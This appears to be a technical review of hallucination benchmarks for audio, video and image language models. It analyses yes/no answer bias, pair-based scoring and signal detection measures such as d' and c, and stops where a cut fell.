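Neither GroundingGPT nor Reka-core could distinguish true claims from false ones, and both were right about half the time. GroundingGPT answered yes to every question, which gave it perfect perception accuracy. Reka-core answered yes to only 25% of the true claims and 24% of the false ones, so it scored much higher on resisting hallucinations.

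VideoLLaMA2 also answered no somewhat too often, but it answered yes to 77.5% of the true claims and only 6% of the false ones. It was the most accurate of the ten models by nearly 10 points, but ranked ninth on perception accuracy.

The models accepted false claims about sounds more often than false claims about sights. In the group that mixes the two, Gemini-1.5-pro accepted 10% of the false claims about objects and 56% of those about sounds. Leng and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger amount of visual material in training data. When they gradually blurred the picture in one example, the model became less likely to report a sound that only the picture suggested. This supports the idea that the picture causes such errors, though one example cannot show how often.

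### Whether safety training explains the bias towards no

Leng and colleagues suggest that Reka-core and VideoLLaMA2 answer no so often because safety training led them to reject uncertain claims. This is a reasonable guess, since developers train models to avoid unsupported statements, but CMM's results give it little support.

A general habit of caution should affect questions about pictures as well as sounds. Reka-core showed almost no bias on questions about things in the video, saying yes to 46% of the visual-language questions and 49% of the audio-dominance questions. On questions about sounds, it said yes to only 25% in the audio-language group and 33% in the visual-dominance group. A general rule to say no when unsure could still produce this pattern if the model was less sure about sounds, so safety training remains a possible explanation. But Reka-core's basic problem with sound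 was that it could not tell true claims from false ones, and caution alone does not cause that. VideoLLaMA2 said no slightly too often in most groups but yes too often in the language-dominance group, which does not look like a general rule either.

Gemini-1.5-pro's answers are even harder to explain by safety training. It answered yes to 90% of CMM's audio-language questions, but to only 4% of Kuan and Lee's questions about whether a sound was present. The recordings and wording differed, and about 11% of its replies in the second test contained no usable yes or no. Even so, a fixed bias from safety training should not reverse between two tests of the same ability.

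Some of Gemini's replies suggest that its training plays a part. Kuan and Lee report that it sometimes described itself as a text-based model that can't listen to sounds. A model that has learned to say this may also answer "no" more often, but the reply could equally come from training text about older models that couldn't process audio.

A bias towards no can also come from missing information. In the same test, a two-step system like the one described earlier answered yes to only 12.5% of the questions, probably because its language model received a short caption that usually did not mention the sound in question.

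The safety explanation is also hard to test because it can fit different results. Leng and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's balanced answers to safety training as well, and suggest that too much training on human preferences may be why GroundingGPT always answers yes. If such training can produce a yes-bias, a no-bias or no bias, then we can infer little from a model's bias about how its developers trained it. Comparing one model before and after safety training would be much more informative, but Leng and colleagues compared only finished models that differ in many other ways.

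### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Newer audio models still differ widely in how readily they say yes. *HalluAudio* has 260 questions about sounds that are present in a recording and 257 about randomly chosen sounds that are not. Qwen2-Audio correctly answered 97.6% of the questions about present sounds but only 11.4% of those about absent sounds. GPT-4o-Audio scored 95.4% and 39.8%, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 88.0% and 98.2%.

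Gemini-2.5-Flash answered only 10.1% of questions correctly when the sound was present and 78.2% when it was absent. This resembles a strong bias towards no, but the model also often refused to answer. A refusal counts as wrong whether the right answer is yes or no, so it lowers both scores, whereas a bias towards no lowers the score for present sounds and raises the score for absent ones. Tests that report only right and wrong answers cannot separate refusals from a bias towards no.

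Some questions assume a false detail about a recording instead of asking whether it is there. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) uses plausibly worded questions whose assumptions a model has to check against the audio. Of the ten models tested, Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest hallucination rates, but both rates were still above 30% of responses. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was low partly because it sometimes declined to answer. It declined about three quarters of the questions about speech and everyday sounds that required background knowledge.

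Qwen2.5-Omni does much worse when a picture accompanies the sound. *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs* (Mi, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested it and another open omni-modal model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, on parts of CMM and AVHBench. The paper reports accuracy and an F1 score with yes as the positive answer, from which we can estimate the hit and false-alarm rates.

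| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | CMM, sounds suggested by the picture | 69% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | CMM, sights suggested by the sound | 72% | 94% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | AVHBench, sounds | 68% | 99% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | AVHBench, sights | 74% | 89% | 41% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | CMM, sounds suggested by the picture | 78% | 94% | 37% |
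| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | CMM, sights suggested by the sound | 68% | 90% | 54% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | AVHBench, sounds | 73% | 79% | 33% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | AVHBench, sights | 75% | 79% | 29% |

Qwen2.5-Omni rejected nearly all of the randomly chosen sounds in HalluAudio, but here it accepted more than half of the false claims about sounds. The object that would make the sound is visible, which can make a false claim more plausible, so as with POPE's harder questions, the result doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a lower threshold for saying yes.

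The two models had almost the same accuracy on AVHBench's questions about sights, 74% and 75%. But Qwen2.5-Omni accepted more of both the true and the false claims, so it was more inclined to say yes but no worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. On the questions about sounds, much of MiniCPM's five-point lead in accuracy also comes from being less inclined to say yes.

Other papers from late 2026 report similar accuracies for open models without any correction. In *PACD*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that OmniVinci, another omni-modal model, scored 81.0% on CMM's visual-dominance group and 83.8% on its audio-dominance group, but 72.2% on AVHBench's questions about sounds and 68.8% on those about sights. The 3B version of Qwen2.5-Omni scored 15 points higher than the 7B version on audio dominance, though a difference in answer bias could account for some of that gap.

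Small differences between scores from different papers mean little. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with no correction, on AVHBench's questions about sounds, Mi and colleagues report 67.6%, Sun and colleagues 73.0%, and Ra, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation*, 73.4%. This gap of nearly six points for the same model on the same task is larger than some of the improvements that such papers report.

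These models often have the right information even when they answer wrongly. Mi and colleagues retested models on the questions they had answered wrongly with both sound and picture, this time giving them only the relevant input. The models got 53% to 74% of these questions right on CMM and 32% to 46% on AVHBench. These figures overstate what the models perceived, because with only two possible answers, any change to a wrong answer makes it right. If removing the picture merely made a model answer "no" more often, many of its wrong "yes" answers would become correct. The true claims it began to reject would not be counted, because the figures leave out questions it had first answered correctly.

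Ra and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting hits and false alarms separately over all the questions. Their method identifies whether a question is about the sound, the picture or both, and gives more weight to that input. On average across their tests, the hit rate rose from 78.8% to 84.7% and the false-alarm rate fell from 23.6% to 19.3%. None of the thresholds they tried on the uncorrected models' scores gave such a high hit rate with such a low false-alarm rate.

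## Paired questions and how pairs are scored

VideoHallucer, the video test that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, pairs a basic question about something true of the clip with a hallucinated question that contains a false claim. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers yes to the basic question and no to the hallucinated one. A model that always answers yes would therefore score zero, compared with 50% on a balanced set of single questions.

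### How annotators wrote VideoHallucer's pairs

VideoHallucer divides false claims into intrinsic ones, which contradict the video, and extrinsic ones, which the video cannot confirm. It has five categories of 200 pairs each.

| Category | Videos | Basic question | Hallucinated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and relation (intrinsic) | 183, average 7 seconds | Names an object in the clip, or an action or position that links two objects | Names an object that looks similar, or a different relation |
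| Temporal (intrinsic) | 165, average 34 seconds | States when an event happens, which of two comes first or which lasts longer | States the reverse |
| Semantic detail (intrinsic) | 400, average 14 seconds | Describes a detail such as a number of objects, a text or a setting | Gets the detail wrong |
| Factual (extrinsic) | 200, average 187 seconds | Describes a step in a how-to video or the content of a lecture | Adds something true of the world that the video does not contain |
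| Non-factual (extrinsic) | The same 200 | The same questions as in the factual category | Changes the basic question so that it is untrue |

Much of the work was semi-automatic. For objects and relations, Wang and colleagues used templates such as "Is there a dog in the video?" to turn existing labels into basic questions, and annotators then wrote the false alternatives. For the temporal category, they chose clear cases from videos with timed event labels. An event at "the beginning" lies entirely within the first third of the video, and the longer of two events lasts at least twice as long as the other. For semantic details, they used software to find pairs of very similar clips, and annotators wrote questions about the differences. This category has 400 clips for 400 questions, so the two questions in a pair seem to be about different clips. People then checked all the pairs in two rounds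 for correctness, ambiguity and fluency.

In the data that Wang and colleagues released, one pair from the factual category is about a video on making beef tacos. The basic question is whether, based on the video, we should drain off the fat and move the meat to a bowl, and the right answer is yes. The hallucinated question is whether we should fill the shells and top them with sour cream, cheese and lettuce. People do make tacos this way, but the annotators had cut the final steps from the video, so the right answer is no. A model that treats "should we" as a question about cooking will answer yes, even if it has processed the video without error.

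Models rejected these claims much less often than untrue ones. Gemini-1.5-Pro correctly answered 19% of the hallucinated questions in the factual category and 54.5% in the non-factual category. PLLaVA, an open model, scored 18% and 53.5%. The videos and basic questions are the same in both categories, so the gap comes from the hallucinated questions.

Three people who took the test correctly answered 90% of the basic questions, 88.8% of the hallucinated questions and 85% of the pairs. GPT-4o, the best model, scored 75.1%, 74.2% and 53.3%. The three people agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.56), so some questions may be unclear.

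Wang and colleagues also compared the pair scores with scores for free descriptions, using LLaVA-1.5 and 100 photographs. The pair scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the share of real objects that a description mentioned, but only −0.14 with CHAIR, a score for invented objects where lower is better. They take these results as evidence that the test is a reliable alternative to grading descriptions, but the correlation with CHAIR is weak support for that.

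Papers count the questions differently. Five categories of 200 pairs make 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 questions, but Wang and colleagues count 1,800 because two categories share their basic questions. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also used 948 videos, but with 976 pairs and 1,952 answers. It reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 52.0% of pairs correct without any correction, while *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) reports 49.6%, so small differences between papers mean little, as with AVHBench.

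### What guessing scores on pairs

Wang and colleagues want to prevent a model from becoming more accurate on false claims by becoming less accurate on true ones. Under the pair rule, a model that always answers no scores zero, because it fails every basic question.

| Strategy | Accuracy on single questions | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 50% | 0% |
| Always no | 50% | 0% |
| Flip a coin for each answer | 50% | 25% |

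A coin flip gets each answer right half the time, so it gets both right a quarter of the time. A model can score far below 25% on pairs even if it judges what a video shows no worse than chance. On VideoHallucer's temporal questions, Video-ChatGPT got 100% of the basic questions right but none of the hallucinated ones, and so none of the pairs. Nine of the 15 open models and model sizes that Wang and colleagues tested scored below 25% on pairs overall, most of them because they said yes to both questions. Two others, Valley2 and VideoChat2, got fewer than half of both kinds of question right, possibly because many of their replies contained no clear yes or no.

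*ELV-Halluc* (Lu and colleagues, 2025), a test for long videos made up of several events, uses pairs for the same reasons. According to its supplement, pairing lowers the expected score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. The supplement also reports that most models tend to give both questions the same answer because they cannot tell the true caption from the false one, which brings the lowest scores down to 1%.

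ELV-Halluc goes a step further and compares two kinds of false caption. In one example, a news presenter reports on measles while a screen behind him shows a box of vaccine. One false caption replaces the box with the flags of the United States and Ukraine, which appear elsewhere in the programme. Another replaces it with a COVID-19 test, which does not appear at all. A model that rejects the test but accepts the flags has probably recognized what is in the video but assigned it to the wrong event. *ELV-Halluc* calls this semantic aggregation hallucination (SAH). *EVA* (2026), a paper on a model that searches a video for relevant moments before it answers, gives the formula:

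SAH ratio = (OutAcc − InAcc) / (1 − InAcc)

Here InAcc is the accuracy when the false detail comes from elsewhere in the video, and OutAcc is the accuracy when it comes from outside the video. Lower ratios are better. The subtraction reduces the effect of a general yes-bias, since that bias lowers both accuracies. But if a model always says yes, both accuracies are zero, and the ratio is also zero, which looks like an excellent result.

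This may have happened to EVA. Gong and colleagues measured an SAH ratio of −0.5% for EVA and 5.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but accuracy on the pairs was 0.6% for EVA and 14.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. EVA's developers report a ratio of 5% and the highest accuracy of all the models they compared. Gong and colleagues say it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether the model or the metric failed. A constant answer would produce an accuracy close to zero, but so would replies that the scoring program could not read.

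### The same question about two clips

Most of VideoHallucer's pairs keep the clip the same and change the claim. A model could therefore answer a pair correctly without using the video, because one claim may sound more likely than the other. For example, a model that says yes to sensible cooking steps and no to odd ones could get many of the non-factual pairs right.

Asking the same question about two clips with opposite correct answers closes this gap. A model that ignores the clip gives the same answer both times, so it gets one right and the other wrong. *VIDHALLUC* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) groups 5,002 videos into pairs of this kind. The question for both clips is "Is the prominent action in the video …?", and the correct answer is yes for one and no for the other. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

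*VidHalluc* (2025) used two programs that measure similarity to find pairs of clips that models might confuse. One program was trained on captioned pictures and mainly reflects what a scene is about. The other was trained on pictures alone and mainly reflects what a scene looks like. Pairs were kept if they scored above 0.9 on the first and below 0.6 on the second. According to the paper's supplement, paired clips from two of the three source collections come from the same longer video, while clips from the third were paired at random. GPT-4 extracted the actions from existing captions, and reviewers removed clips with no clear action or more than one. Nine people then checked the automatically written questions and answers for all of the test's tasks and corrected about 11% of them.

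VidHalluc also asks whether the scene changes during a video. For this it uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when all answers are right, −1 when all are wrong and about 0 for guessing. Li, Im and Fazli rescale it:

score = ((MCC + 1) / 2)²

The result is squared to lower the scores of models that always give the same answer. By the usual convention, such a model has an MCC of 0, so squaring lowers its score from 0.5 to 0.25. Random guessing also scores about 0.25, so unlike pair accuracy, this score does not rank always giving the same answer below random guessing.

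The clips in a VidHalluc pair look different by design, and *No Place to Hide* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) objects that a model's errors could therefore come from the background or camera movement. The paper's own test, Vidpair-Halluc, uses AI-generated videos to keep the background nearly constant within a pair. GPT-4.1 writes a three-part story with a gap for the action, which is filled differently in each version. For example, a woman might choose a dress in one version and fold it in the other. Image and video generators produce three five-second clips for each version, and each clip after the first starts from the last frame of the previous one. For questions about order, the second video is the first one played backwards.

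The backgrounds in ordinary Vidpair-Halluc pairs scored 0.94 on one measure of visual similarity, compared with 0.21 for random pairs. The score was 0.81 for pairs where the person or object in question fills much of the scene, and in those pairs the measure covers only part of the picture. Reviewers discarded pairs with visible faults or changes in the background. Most models did much worse on Vidpair-Halluc than on VidHalluc, but the backgrounds may not be the only reason, since Vidpair-Halluc uses generated videos and VidHalluc uses real ones.

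Vidpair-Halluc has two accuracy scores for yes/no questions. Question-pair accuracy requires the right answer to the same question for both videos in a pair, while video-pair accuracy requires right answers to all the questions about one video. The main score is their weighted average. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 49%, and people scored 74%.

This average is more lenient toward constant answers than VideoHallucer's rule. LLaMA-VID said yes to at least 95% of the questions, judging by the published gaps between models' yes rates and the share of questions whose correct answer is yes. Getting a pair of videos right requires answering no once, so LLaMA-VID can have got at most about 9% of those pairs right. Its combined score was still 19%, probably partly because yes was the right answer to every question about some videos.

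### The same claim in opposite wordings

A pair can also keep the same clip and claim and change only the wording. For MoHallBench, Chen and colleagues ask "Does the video show …?" and then "Does the video show no one …?" about the same action, such as drinking. The right answers are yes then no if someone is drinking, and no then yes if nobody is.

Consistency is the share of pairs in which the two answers are opposite. A model that always answers yes has a consistency of 0%, and flipping a coin gives 50%. A model can have a consistency of 100% and still be wrong. For example, a model that treats every action in a question as present will always answer yes to the plain wording and no to the reversed wording.

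Consistency can therefore distinguish a habit of answering "yes" from a readiness to accept what the question describes. The test of missing outcomes uses both full clips and clips cut before the outcome, such as a dive that ends before the diver reaches the water. Across both kinds of clip, InternVL3 gave opposite answers to the paired questions in 94.5% of cases. But only 5.6% of its answers about the cut clips were right, because it treated the outcome as present however the question was worded. MiniCPM-V-4.5 gave opposite answers in only 9.1% of cases, because it said yes to nearly everything.

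Chen and colleagues conclude from results like InternVL3's that response bias is not the main cause of the errors. Their evidence supports this for a habit of saying "yes", but not for response bias more broadly, because a model that accepts claims on very little evidence would also give consistent answers.

Chen and colleagues also average accuracy over the two wordings to cancel out yes-bias. This can favour the wrong model, because a model that always answers yes gets one of the two wordings right for every clip and so scores 50% even on clips where the action is absent. MiniCPM-V-4.5 came close to this with 48.7% on the cut clips, the best result of the ten models. Tarsier2, which was much better at rejecting missing outcomes in the plain wording, averaged 30.1%. Chen and colleagues warn that the averages are unreliable when consistency is low, and this comparison is a clear example.

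Their pair accuracy is harder to interpret. They define it as the share of pairs in which a model answers both wordings correctly, but the published scores do not fit that definition if both wordings are about the same clip. InternVL3 answered nearly all questions about the full clips correctly in both wordings, and full clips are half the total, so it should score about 50% on missing outcomes, but the published figure is 5.5%. The scores do fit if each pair instead uses the same wording for two clips, one with the action and one without. If so, pair accuracy measures the same thing as VidHalluc's rule.

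Reversed questions also test whether a model understands negation. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL about absent actions that were easy to tell apart from the one in the clip. It answered 99.2% of the plain questions correctly but only 76% of the reversed ones. The model could tell that the actions were absent, so most of the extra errors must come from the wording. The question is awkward in English too, because someone who answers "no" to "Does the video show no one dancing?" may mean that nobody is dancing.

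Reversed questions are not always harder. When the dives ended 30% of the way through, Qwen3-VL correctly answered 13.9% of the plain questions and 41.4% of the reversed ones. The right answer to the reversed question was yes, so a tendency to say yes would help. When an action typical for an object was absent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got about 76% of the plain questions right and almost none of the reversed ones, so it was usually saying no to both. A low score on reversed questions can come from poor perception, trouble with negation or a preference for one answer.

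*Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents HAVEN, a test of about 6,500 questions. HAVEN also has two versions of each yes/no question, one whose right answer is yes and one whose right answer is no. Its bias score is the share of pairs in which a model's responses to the two versions differ. Taken literally, this would count every fully correct pair as biased, because the right answers themselves differ. The score makes sense only if "differ" means that one response is right and the other wrong.

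On that reading, a constant answer gives a bias score of 100%, random guessing gives 50% and perfect answers give 0%. But a model that always gets both versions wrong would also score 0%. The score does not show whether a model prefers yes or no, and it also rises when the questions are hard. A model with no bias that gets each answer right 70% of the time, independently, would score 42%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 42% on the yes/no questions, and the 16 models that Gao and colleagues tested ranged from 34% to 66%. Scores near the bottom of this range are therefore not evidence of bias.

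### What a moderate bias does to a pair score

Pair scoring gives no credit for always giving the same answer, but a milder bias toward "yes" or "no" still lowers the score. A model cannot get more pairs right than hallucinated questions, however well it does on the basic ones. A model with a yes-bias can therefore raise its pair score by answering "no" more often, just as it can raise its plain accuracy.

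One example is an experiment by Wang and colleagues with their method, Self-PEP, in which a model describes the video, answers the question using its description, explains that answer and then answers again. The table shows the results for three models on questions about objects and relations. The d' estimates treat every wrong reply as the opposite answer.

| Model | Basic questions right | Hallucinated questions right | Pairs right | d' |
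|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 95.5% → 72.5% | 7% → 53% | 6% → 33.5% | 0.2 → 0.7 |
| Video-LLaVA | 95% → 72% | 38% → 75% | 34.5% → 52% | 1.3 → 1.3 |
| LLaMA-VID | 78.5% → 60% | 59% → 74.5% | 43.5% → 44.5% | 1.0 → 0.9 |

Video-LLaVA's pair score rose by 17.5 points, although it became no better at telling true claims from false ones. Its accuracy on single questions rose by only 7 points, so scoring by pairs magnified the effect of the bias. LLaMA-VID also gave more "no" answers, but it started with a weaker yes-bias and gained only one point. Only Video-ChatGPT seems to have improved at distinguishing true claims from false ones, and part of its gain came from losing its yes-bias.

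These results also show that the pair rule does not achieve its stated aim. Video-LLaVA's score on the basic questions fell by 23 points, the kind of loss Wang and colleagues wanted to prevent, yet its pair score rose. The rule prevents a model from gaining if it rejects every true claim, but a model can still gain if it rejects some true claims while also rejecting more false ones.

Yes-bias also affects comparisons between models. In Gong and colleagues' tests, EVA got 88.3% of VideoHallucer's basic questions and 45.8% of its hallucinated questions right, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 74.6% and 68.8% right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B led by 10.5 points on pairs, 49.6% to 39.1%, but by less than five points in average accuracy on single questions. A rough estimate of d', which measures discrimination separately from answer bias, is 1.1 for EVA and 1.15 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B based on these averages, so most of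 the gap in pair accuracy comes from EVA's stronger yes-bias.

Cai and colleagues propose a way to correct a model's answers without retraining it, and report that the method raised Video-LLaVA's pair score on VideoHallucer from 27.9% to 32.0%. Video-LLaVA had a strong yes-bias in Wang and colleagues' tests, so the gain could come from better use of the video or from answering no slightly more often. Readers cannot tell which, because Cai and colleagues give only the pair score, without separate results for basic and hallucinated questions.

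## Measuring answer bias and separating it from the ability to tell true from false

A pair score mixes answer bias with the ability to tell true claims from false ones, so many papers print a measure of bias beside it. The simplest is the yes rate. Guan and colleagues defined two more for HALLUSIONBENCH, and Wang and colleagues adopted both for VideoHallucer:

Yes Percentage Difference = (yes answers − questions whose right answer is yes) / all questions

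False Positive Ratio = wrong answers that are yes / all wrong answers

The Yes Percentage Difference is the same gap that Chan and colleagues use to measure yes-bias. Both papers treat a difference near 0 and a ratio near 0.5 as signs of little bias. The table shows what four extreme strategies would score on a balanced test.

| Strategy | Yes rate | Yes Percentage Difference | False Positive Ratio | Accuracy | Pair accuracy |
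|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 50% | 0 | No wrong answers | 100% | 100% |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| Always wrong | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Always yes | 100% | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0% |

A perfect model, a model that guesses at random and a model that gets every answer wrong can therefore all have a yes rate of 50%. This is a problem when a paper treats a more balanced yes rate as progress, as *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) does for image models.

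Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Video Representations with Spatiotemporal-Semantic Residual to Mitigate Hallucinations*, do the same for video. They train a small network that adjusts the video encoder's output and leave the rest of the model unchanged. On VideoHallucer, this raised Video-LLaVA's pair score from 16.8% to 27.5%, and lowered its Yes Percentage Difference from 0.36 to 0.05 and its False Positive Ratio from 0.91 to 0.51. Random guessing would score 25%, 0 and 0.5, so these results on their own are not evidence that the adjusted model tells true claims from false ones much better than chance. Its accuracy on general questions about videos rose slightly, from 40.9% to 42.8%, so the network probably did no harm.

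The paper's ablations (runs with parts of the method changed or removed) have the same problem. The pair score reached 28% only in the two runs where the Yes Percentage Difference was 0.07 or less. In the other runs, the difference was at least 0.22 and the score was below 27%. Gao, Zhao and colleagues conclude that both parts of their training objective are needed, but removing one of them also restored much of the yes-bias, which could explain the lower score.

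The two measures are closely linked. If every reply is a clear yes or no,

False Positive Ratio = 0.5 + Yes Percentage Difference / (2 × error rate)

The ratio therefore gives no information about bias beyond the difference and the accuracy. For a fixed nonzero difference, it also moves further from 0.5 as accuracy rises. With a Yes Percentage Difference of 0.05, the ratio is 0.55 for a model that gets half its answers wrong and 0.75 for one that gets a tenth wrong.

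The formula can also reveal inconsistent figures. For another method, Gao, Zhao and colleagues list a difference of 0.36 and a ratio of 0.18. A surplus of yes answers that large means that about 70% or more of the wrong answers must be yes, so 0.18 is probably a misprint. The figures for their own method on Video-LLaVA would imply an error rate above 100%, unless some replies were neither yes nor no.

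Unclear replies lower both measures, because they count as wrong answers but not as yes answers. Wang and colleagues report a Yes Percentage Difference of −0.24 for VideoChat2 and conclude that it tends to say no. But its published scores imply that it answered yes to about 22% of the false claims, no to 26%, and neither to the remaining half. By the same calculation, Valley2 gave unclear replies to 47% of the false claims. VideoChat2's apparent bias toward no may therefore be largely due to unclear replies.

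### Signal detection theory

Experiments on human sight and hearing face the same difficulty, since some people report a faint tone more readily than others. Researchers mainly analyse these experiments with signal detection theory, which estimates discriminability and bias separately, as Landy explains in *Signal Detection Theory*. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the theory suits any area of psychology in which people must tell two types of stimulus apart.

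*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) applies signal detection theory to airport security officers. An officer who stops more bags will find more weapons but also search more harmless luggage. The theory assumes that each image gives the officer some amount of evidence for a weapon, measured on a single scale. The evidence is noisy, so a harmless bag sometimes looks more suspicious than a dangerous one. The officer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

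For a hallucination test, replace the bag with a claim about a clip. Suppose that the evidence for true claims and the evidence for false claims both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and that the means are d' apart. If zero lies halfway between the means, true claims average d'/2 and false ones −d'/2. A model with its criterion at c then has these rates:

H = Φ(d'/2 − c)

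F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The inverse function, z, turns a share back into a position on the scale, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Applying z to both equations gives z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other leaves d', and adding them leaves −2c:

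d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A model with a d' of 0 accepts true and false claims equally often. The value of c is negative when the model leans towards yes and positive when it leans towards no. When c is 0, the model rejects true claims as often as it accepts false ones. Readers can calculate d' and c for any test that publishes separate results for true and false claims, as CMM does with its two scores.

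The yes rate can change even when c stays the same. If a model's d' improves from 1 to 3 while c stays at −0.5, its hit rate rises from 84% to 98%, its false-alarm rate falls from 50% to 16%, and its yes rate on a balanced test falls from 67% to 57%. Bias appears to decrease when measured by the Yes Percentage Difference, which falls from 0.17 to 0.07, but appears to increase when measured by the False Positive Ratio, which rises from 0.76 to 0.87.

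### How much a pair score can gain from a change in bias

The table shows results for a hypothetical model with a d' of 1.27 as its criterion moves. Pair accuracy is the hit rate multiplied by the share of false claims rejected, which assumes that errors on the two questions in a pair are independent.

| c | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Yes rate | Accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
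| −1.5 | 98.4% | 19.4% | 90% | 58.9% | 19% |
| −1 | 94.9% | 35.8% | 80% | 65.3% | 34% |
| −0.5 | 87.2% | 55.4% | 66% | 71.3% | 48% |
| 0 | 73.7% | 73.7% | 50% | 73.7% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 55.4% | 87.2% | 34% | 71.3% | 48% |
| 1 | 35.8% | 94.9% | 20% | 65.3% | 34% |

Moving c from −1 to 0 raises pair accuracy by 20 points and ordinary accuracy by 8, although the model is no better at separating true from false. If c had stayed at −1, d' would have had to rise by one unit, to about 2.27, to produce the same gain in pair accuracy.

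Pair accuracy is highest at c = 0, so a shift towards no helps only a model with a yes-bias. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) reports the opposite shift on POPE, where two methods made image models say yes more often. Both methods contrast a model's normal output with its output from inputs meant to provoke hallucinations. Accuracy gains depended heavily on whether the extra yes answers brought the model closer to a balance between yes and no.

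Wang and colleagues found that Video-LLaVA got 95.1% of VideoHallucer's basic questions and 20.3% of its hallucinated questions right. By the same calculation, its d' is about 0.8 and its c is about −1.2. With the same d' and a c of 0, it would get 66% of each kind of question and about 44% of pairs right. This is well above the 27.5% that it reached with Gao, Zhao and colleagues' network, so better perception isn't needed to explain that gain. The 44% is only a rough estimate, because the calculation treats VideoHallucer's very different categories as one.

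### Results for image and video models

*CAST* (2026) reports raw counts, so the rates, d' and c in the table can be calculated from them with few assumptions. Each version has 1,500 true and 1,500 false claims. The method uses captions to steer an image model's attention, and the paper describes the result as a large reduction in the yes-bias of LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE.

| POPE version | Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d' | c |
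|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Original | 91% | 18% | 86.2% | 2.2 | −0.21 |
| Popular | With CAST | 85% | 8% | 88.6% | 2.4 | +0.18 |
| Random | Original | 89% | 13% | 88.1% | 2.4 | −0.06 |
| Random | With CAST | 86% | 6% | 90.2% | 2.7 | +0.26 |

CAST more than halved the false alarms, but the original model had little yes-bias to remove. On the popular version, CAST turned a slight lean towards yes into an almost equal lean towards no, and on the random version it left the model further from balance than before. CAST did improve the model's ability to tell true from false, raising d' by 0.2 to 0.3. Without bias, the original model would have scored about 87% on the popular version, so a change of criterion alone could not have produced the 88.6% it scored with CAST.

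For video, *Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports d' and c directly. The researchers took videos with a clear moment of contact or release, such as a shoe leaving a foot, and cut that moment out of half of them. They then showed each model a frame of the moment and asked whether it had appeared in the video.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d' | c |
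|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57% | 37% | 60% | 0.51 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 67% | 58% | 0.51 | −0.70 |

Gemini had a much higher false alarm rate for the missing frame, but it also recognized far more of the frames that had appeared, and the two models have the same d'. On this evidence, the models differ in how readily they answer yes. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that Gemini hallucinates the missing frame much more often, which is true only of its false alarms.

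The equality in d' is weak evidence, because each model saw only 60 clips made from 20 videos. Even if all 60 were independent, each d' would have a standard error of about 0.35. One model could therefore be considerably better than the other, and neither is clearly better than chance. The difference in c is more than three times its standard error. People scored 80% on a subset of the questions, so the task is possible.

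Ra and colleagues' method for sound and picture, which raised hits while reducing false alarms, also looks good by these measures. The average hit and false-alarm rates give a d' of about 1.5 before the method is applied and 1.9 after, with c close to 0 both times.

### Whether a change in bias really leaves d' alone

The formulas are useful only if d' stays the same when only a model's readiness to say yes changes. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on language models that had to judge whether an AI or a person had written a text. Some prompts gave the share of AI texts as 20%, others as 80%. The higher figure moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the criterion did not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts.

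In 14 comparisons, no condition produced nearly constant answers, so d' was easiest to estimate. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14, while d' shifted reliably in 3 and changed by only 0.10 on average. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to refusals, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. Its title states a similar result. Both studies used text, so they support the method for language models in general but did not test it on video or audio clips.

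Several things can still make d' or c misleading.

**Unequal variances.** The formulas assume that evidence varies as much for true claims as for false ones. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 security officers check X-ray images of bags, first as usual and then with instructions to report more readily. The officers' d' fell, although their ability should not have changed. This is probably because some weapons are much easier to spot than others, so evidence varies more for bags that contain one. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* also recommends caution with d' in yes/no detection because of unequal variances.

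Sterchi and colleagues recommend an additional measure that allows for this:

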